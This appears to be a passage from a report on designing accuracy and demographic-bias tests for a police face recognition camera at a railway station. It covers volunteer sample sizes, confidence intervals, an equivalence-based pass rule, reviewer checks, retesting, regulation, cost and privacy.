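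| How rare the target is | About one correct alert per 1,600 faces in London | 37 per 1,000 patients for severe eye disease in India, about 6 per 1,000 for lung cancer in Britain | Most cameras never see a gun | Varies by mission |
| What happens if the system can't judge an image | No alert | A person reviews the image or examines the patient | No alert | The operator can decide, if the system signals its uncertainty |
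| Who bears a miss | Possible victims of the wanted person | The patient | Students and staff | Troops and civilians whom the target threatens |
| Who bears a false alarm | The person police stop | The patient, and staff who do extra tests | The student police confront | People near the wrongly chosen target |

Face recognition is ahead in measuring rare false alarms, because NIST tests many products on millions of images and retests new versions. Rudnicka and colleagues' comparison was large and named its products, but it was a single study, and 17 of the 25 companies did not take part. A clinic can tolerate a false positive rate of several percent because a specialist sees the patient next, but that rate would make a street camera or a school gun detector unusable.

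Medicine is ahead of policing in finding out whom the software missed and whether using it helps. Screening programmes can follow the patients they cleared and count those who later become ill, whereas a wanted person who walks past a camera without an alert usually leaves no record. The chest X-ray trial also compared days when the software reordered the radiologists' queue with days when it did not. The Metropolitan Police's deployment log has no comparison days without cameras, so its arrest totals can't show how many of those arrests officers would have made anyway.

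## How to design a test for one deployment

In a hypothetical deployment, a police force wants to put a face recognition camera above the ticket gates of a railway station, where about 20,000 people pass each day. It plans to compare their faces with a watchlist of 5,000 images, and will accept at most one false alert per 1,000 people in each demographic group. To learn how many wanted people the camera will miss, the force has to test it at the station.

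### What each error costs

A false alert subjects an innocent passenger to at least a few minutes of questioning. The National Physical Laboratory points out that it may also log the person on the watchlist as having been at the station when they were somewhere else. A miss leaves the police no worse off than they would be without a camera, unless they have moved officers elsewhere because they trust the camera.

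If five people on the watchlist pass each day and the system finds 85% of them, officers receive about four correct alerts. At the limit of 1 in 1,000, they also receive about 20 false alerts. The force therefore keeps that limit but also requires at least half of all alerts to be correct. It writes down the full pass rule before anyone sees a result, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results.

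### The conditions at the gates

The force next lists the conditions in which it intends to use the camera, and what it will do outside them.

| Condition | Range in the example | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 4 to 10 metres from the camera | The software ignores the face |
| Face size | At least 60 pixels wide | The software ignores the face |
| Light | Daylight and the station's normal lighting at night | Staff switch the camera off, for example if lamps fail |
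| Crowd | Up to 70 people a minute | Staff pause the deployment |
| Head angle | Up to 30 degrees from the camera | The software may fail, and the tester counts a miss |

The force can rule out a camera position before any trial by calculating how many pixels wide a face will be. If a picture 1,920 pixels wide covers six metres of gates, a face 15 centimetres wide is only 48 pixels across. Narrowing the view to four metres gives 72 pixels, but the force then needs a second camera for the other gates. A face also looks narrower as it turns, so Aykac and colleagues used head height to decide whether a face was large enough.

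A wanted person who looks down or never comes close enough still counts as a miss.

The force then records the gates on ordinary days and measures the size and angle of the faces, the light, and how many people wear hats or look at their phones. It doesn't need to identify anyone to do this. Aykac and colleagues synchronised the clocks on all their cameras and logged the weather every minute, so they could match each clip to its conditions. If the hit rate at the station drops one day, an extra camera at eye level, like their control cameras, can help show whether that day's volunteers were hard to recognise or the main camera had a poor view.

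The force can also use the footage to decide how volunteers should behave. The National Physical Laboratory asked its volunteers not to look down at their phones because it wanted to measure accuracy on faces that the software processed. The station test has to measure the hit rate for everyone on the watchlist, so if a fifth of passengers look at their phones, a fifth of the volunteers should too.

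### How many volunteers

According to the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), a force can measure its hit rate only by seeding the crowd with volunteers whose photographs are on the watchlist. The tester can also measure false alerts by replaying the same video with the volunteers' photographs removed from the list, as in the 2022 street trial.

False alerts determine how many people the test needs. By the 3/n rule, showing that the false alert rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 people with no false alerts, if each person counts once. Showing this for each of six groups defined by sex and ethnicity would take 18,000 volunteers.

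A longer test list reduces this number. The force replays the video against 200,000 custody photographs, 40 times as many as on the real watchlist. A rate of 1 in 1,000 on the real list corresponds to about 3.9% on the long one. Each group has 200 volunteers and passes if no more than three of them set off a false alert on any of their walks. If the true share were 3.9%, a group would pass only about 4% of the time. Counting people instead of alerts is cautious, because the share of people who set off at least one alert can't be lower than the average rate per walk.

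The long list has to resemble the real one in age, sex and ethnicity, since these affect who triggers false alerts. Some forces would have to collect that information first. For example, under its live facial recognition policy, Essex Police (2026) does not normally keep a breakdown of its watchlists by race or gender. A one-off anonymous count would be enough for the test. The tester should also replay the video against the real list, in case one of its photographs resembles many passengers.

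Each volunteer walks past four times, once at a quiet time and once at a busy time in daylight, and the same again after dark. In mid-March, when the sun sets at about six, one visit can cover all four. Sadek and colleagues reported that the Metropolitan Police's system still needed testing at night and in crowds, so the tester reports results for these conditions separately. The tester invites the same mix of groups each day, because otherwise a group that attended on a bright day would seem easier to recognise.

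The main test therefore has 1,200 volunteers and 4,800 walks. To calculate the confidence interval on the hit rate, the tester also needs to know how similar one person's walks are. The National Physical Laboratory reported a standard error of 0.9 percentage points for 3,988 walks, which implies a correlation of about 0.27. With four walks each, the design effect is 1.81. If the hit rate is 85%, the intervals are:

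| Result | Walks | Equivalent independent walks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4,800 | 2,650 | 84% to 86% |
| One condition | 1,200 | 1,200 | 83% to 87% |
| One group | 800 | 440 | 82% to 88% |
| One group in one condition | 200 | 200 | 80% to 90% |

### Setting the threshold

The force first sets the threshold using the walks of another 300 volunteers, 50 from each group. These volunteers can't take part in the main test, because the force would then be checking the threshold on the same faces it had used to choose it.

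Few of the 300 will set off false alerts near the final threshold, so the tester counts alerts at lower thresholds, where they are more common, and estimates how quickly they become rarer as the threshold rises. The force needs to leave a margin for error in this estimate. If the true share of people who set off alerts were half the limit in every group, the system would have less than a 1% chance of passing in all six. At an eighth of the limit, the chance would be about 90%.

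The test will fail some systems that meet the limit, and a vendor may object to this. The remedy is to recruit more volunteers. A more lenient rule would shift the risk to passengers, because a test with too few volunteers could pass a bad system.

### A pass rule that doesn't assume equality

A small test can easily miss a large difference between groups, as the dispute over NEC's software showed. Yet testers often treat groups as equal when the difference between them isn't statistically significant. The British government's consultation on facial recognition cited a finding of no statistically significant differences at current police settings, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework*.

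Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the system. The tester first decides how large a difference would be acceptable. The system passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin, so it fails if the test is too small to produce a narrow enough interval.

For the station, the force adopts this rule:

1. In every group, no more than 3 of the 200 volunteers set off a false alert on the long list.
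2. In each of the four conditions, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval on the hit rate is at least 75%.
3. For every pair of groups, the 90% confidence interval for the difference in hit rates lies between −10 and +10 percentage points.
4. When the system runs on the real crowd, at least half of its alerts are correct.

Testers use a 90% interval for equivalence because it gives a 5% risk of error at each end. With 200 volunteers in each group, the interval extends about four points either side of the measured difference in hit rates. With a margin of ten points, which is a policy choice, two groups pass if their measured hit rates are within six points of each other. Halving both the margin and the width of the interval would take four times as many volunteers.

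The rule would have changed the verdict on Corsight's software. At a threshold of 55, the National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant variation in hit rates by ethnicity and sex. But the 90% interval for the difference in hit rate between Black men and White men runs from about 4 to 12 points, so the software would fail part 3. One of the 60 Black women set off false alerts. Counting people rather than alerts, the upper bound on the false alert rate for Black women with a 5,000-image list is about 1 in 450, more than twice the station's limit. The software may still meet the limit, but 60 women are too few to show that it does.

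The laboratory also notes that it made many comparisons without correcting for the higher risk of a chance finding. The station's rule avoids this problem by requiring every group to pass. If one group's true rate is above the limit, the system has at most about a 5% chance of passing, however many other groups are tested.

### When one group has most of the false alerts

Suppose 12 of the 1,200 volunteers set off false alerts on the long list, and nine of them belong to one group.

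| Group | Volunteers with a false alert | Estimated rate on the 5,000-image list |
|---|---|---|
| The group with nine | 9 of 200 | 1 in 870 |
| The other five groups | 3 of 1,000 | 1 in 13,300 |
| Everyone | 12 of 1,200 | 1 in 4,000 |

The average is well within the limit, but the system fails because of one group, whose true rate could be as high as about 1 in 500. If this group makes up 5% of passengers, its members receive about 45% of the false alerts at the station.

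The force first checks which photographs caused the nine alerts. If the alerts all came from two or three poor images, the real watchlist may contain similar images, which the force can remove. If they came from nine different photographs, the software probably has difficulty telling members of this group apart. The force can then shorten the list, raise the threshold or choose another product.

To get from nine people to three, the force needs to cut false alerts by two thirds. With software that behaved like Corsight's, it would have to raise the threshold by about 5.5 points, which would lower the hit rate by about three points. A higher threshold can't create new false alerts, so the other five groups still pass. The group that failed needs a new test with 200 different people, because the force chose the new threshold after seeing the results for the first 200.

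### Reviewers and a silent run

So far the test has measured the software without its human reviewers. Essex Police distinguishes the "System" false alert rate from the "Operational" rate, which it measures after the operator has dismissed alerts that look wrong. The operational rate is always the same or lower, so it can make a careless reviewer look useful, even one who brings it to zero by dismissing every alert.

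The tester therefore measures how often reviewers accept false alerts and how often they reject correct ones. The tester takes real false alerts from the replays, mixes them with correct ones, and shows them to the reviewers without saying which are which. If reviewers accept 90% of the correct alerts, an 85% hit rate falls to 76.5%. The tester also breaks the results down by group, because Sadek and colleagues recorded concern that operators may add their own biases. The force applies its limit to the software's rate because reviewers vary and get tired.

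Reviewers also have to be quick. If the exit is 30 metres beyond the gates and people walk at 1.4 metres a second, the software, the reviewer and the officer have about 21 seconds in total. The tester counts an alert that arrives after that as a miss.

Next, the system runs silently for 20 days on the real crowd with the real watchlist. Reviewers judge the alerts from the pictures, but nobody stops a passenger. This gives the force data from 400,000 passes and its first evidence on part 4 of the rule, which depends on how many wanted people use the station.

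The silent run can also set an upper limit on the false alert rate without identifying anyone. If the system produces 150 alerts, the rate over those days was at most about 1 in 2,700, even if every alert was wrong. Observers could record the apparent sex and ethnicity of passers-by, as Essex Police does in its equitability tests, to set a rough limit for each group. But reviewers can mistake a lookalike for the right person, so the force can confirm part 4 only after officers start checking identities.

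### Monitoring and retesting

Once the camera is live, the log will show false alerts but not misses. To check for misses, Essex Police has staff or volunteers walk past at the start of some deployments. If 20 staff walk past the station camera once each and the usual hit rate is 85%, the force could investigate whenever the system recognises 13 or fewer. If the hit rate had not changed, the force would still investigate about 2% of the time. It would detect a fall to 50% about 94% of the time, but a fall to 75% only about 21% of the time. To detect smaller changes, it has to combine the results of many checks that use different people.

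What needs retesting depends on what has changed:

| Change | Retest |
|---|---|
| New software or settings | Replay the volunteers' saved video, then do a short live check |
| New camera, position or lighting | New walks |
| Longer watchlist | Recalculate false alerts, and replay the video if they approach the limit |
| New source of reference photographs | Replay the video with photographs from that source |

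Replacing a few names on the watchlist each day doesn't require a new trial, but the force can automatically compare each new photograph with the volunteers' video and reject any that match several volunteers. Enlarging the watchlist matters more because it raises the false alert rate. If the rate is 1 in 2,500 with 5,000 images, it will be about 1 in 830 with 15,000, which is above the system's limit.

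### What the rules require

The ISO/IEC 19795 testing standard sets no pass mark, so a police force can follow it and still have a poor hit rate. Part 6 covers operational tests, and part 10, published in 2024, covers differences between demographic groups.

The College of Policing bases its suggested limit of 1 in 1,000 on "operational experience to date". Essex Police uses stronger wording, calling its limit a "national and legal requirement". The college sets no minimum hit rate and doesn't say that each group must meet the limit. It says that NIST's tests are only a starting point and that forces will usually learn more by testing their own algorithm on realistic data.

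British courts have required police forces to look for bias. In a case brought by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, the Court of Appeal found in 2020 that South Wales Police had not done enough to check its software for bias. According to Tech Policy Press' *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*, a 2026 High Court ruling in a case brought by Shaun Thompson dealt only with the Metropolitan Police's general policy. The ruling therefore gives other forces little guidance on testing.

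The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises new legislation, with rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, sex and race, a legal code of practice, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. As of 17 November 2026, the government had not put the bill before Parliament. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) asks who will judge whether each application works and how national technical standards will emerge.

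The Home Office says independent testers have examined the algorithm in its live facial recognition vans. But Corsight's software had very different hit rates in two trials, so testing the algorithm alone is not enough. The new code would be more useful if it required measuring the hit rate at each type of site.

In the European Union, a police force would first have to show that it is allowed to use the camera, because the AI Act bans live face recognition by police in public places except for a few purposes. For high-risk systems, the Act requires developers to test against measures and thresholds set in advance, and to state the system's accuracy in its instructions. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, postponed these duties. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that they now apply to biometric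 and law enforcement systems from 2 December 2027. The stated accuracy will still be the developer's figure, which may not hold at a particular station.

US federal agencies have a duty closer to the station's procedure. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, requires them to test high-impact AI before use in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, and to monitor it afterwards. The memorandum doesn't bind city or state police, who run many of the searches that have led to wrongful arrests.

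### Cost and updates

Assuming each volunteer costs £150, a test with 1,500 volunteers would cost £225,000, excluding staff time. That is a lot for one camera, although London's railway trial cost more and did not measure a hit rate.

Forces can share most of this expense. The false-alert test needs 200 people in each group mainly because false alerts are rare. Its result depends largely on the software and the list, so a national laboratory could run it once for each product. The hit rate depends much more on the site, but a local test of it can be small. A test with 100 volunteers walking four times each would cost £15,000 and give a confidence interval of about five points either side of 85%. It would be too small to compare groups, but it would reveal a hit rate as low as the one in the Essex trial. The silent run would then check whether the station's images produce more alerts than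 expected from the laboratory test.

Vendors may update their software faster than a force can arrange trials. Saved video solves much of this problem, because the force can run a new version on old recordings. The National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight's software this way, using recordings from 2022. The force's contract can bar the vendor from changing the software until the new version passes such a test. The vendor must never receive the recordings, or it could tune its product to them. Old video becomes less representative when the camera or the crowd changes, so the force still needs some new walks.

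### Privacy and legitimacy

Saved video creates a privacy problem, because the volunteers' faces and ethnicity stay on file for years. The National Physical Laboratory's volunteers gave informed consent to further police tests of facial recognition. The Metropolitan Police's data office keeps the table linking names to test numbers, so that volunteers can exercise their rights over the data. A police force has to make such arrangements before the trial, particularly if it normally deletes footage quickly. Essex Police, for example, deletes deployment video within 31 days unless it has a legal reason to keep it. In the EU, the amended AI Act widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

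The other passengers haven't consented to the test. In *From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’*, Yeung and Li examine police trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice between 2016 and 2020, and argue that such tests can themselves cause harm and interfere with people's rights. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’* reports that the trials also failed to demonstrate clear benefits and often did not comply adequately with the law. When officers stop people during a trial, those people suffer the consequences of errors that nobody has yet measured.

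The order of the station's test reduces this harm. The force can begin with volunteers in the closed station at night, and abandon a product that fails there before it scans any passengers. Replays and the silent run come next, and officers act on alerts only after the system has passed the first three parts of the rule. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to tests in real conditions. Police may test people without their consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm those people, and the police must delete the data about them afterwards.

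A silent run still scans 400,000 passes by people who didn't agree to it. People who think police should never scan a crowd will object however accurate the system is, and the test can't settle that disagreement. The force can at least announce the run, put up signs, set an end date and commit to publishing the results, even if the system fails.

Whether the intrusion is justified also depends on what the camera achieves. The Home Office cites 173 arrests during a pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, and a 10.5% fall in crime there compared with the previous year. Without similar areas for comparison, nobody can tell how much of that fall the cameras caused. The station could measure its camera's effect better by switching it on only on randomly chosen days and keeping the same number of officers there every day. The difference in arrests between days with and without the camera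 would then show how many wanted people the police caught because of it.
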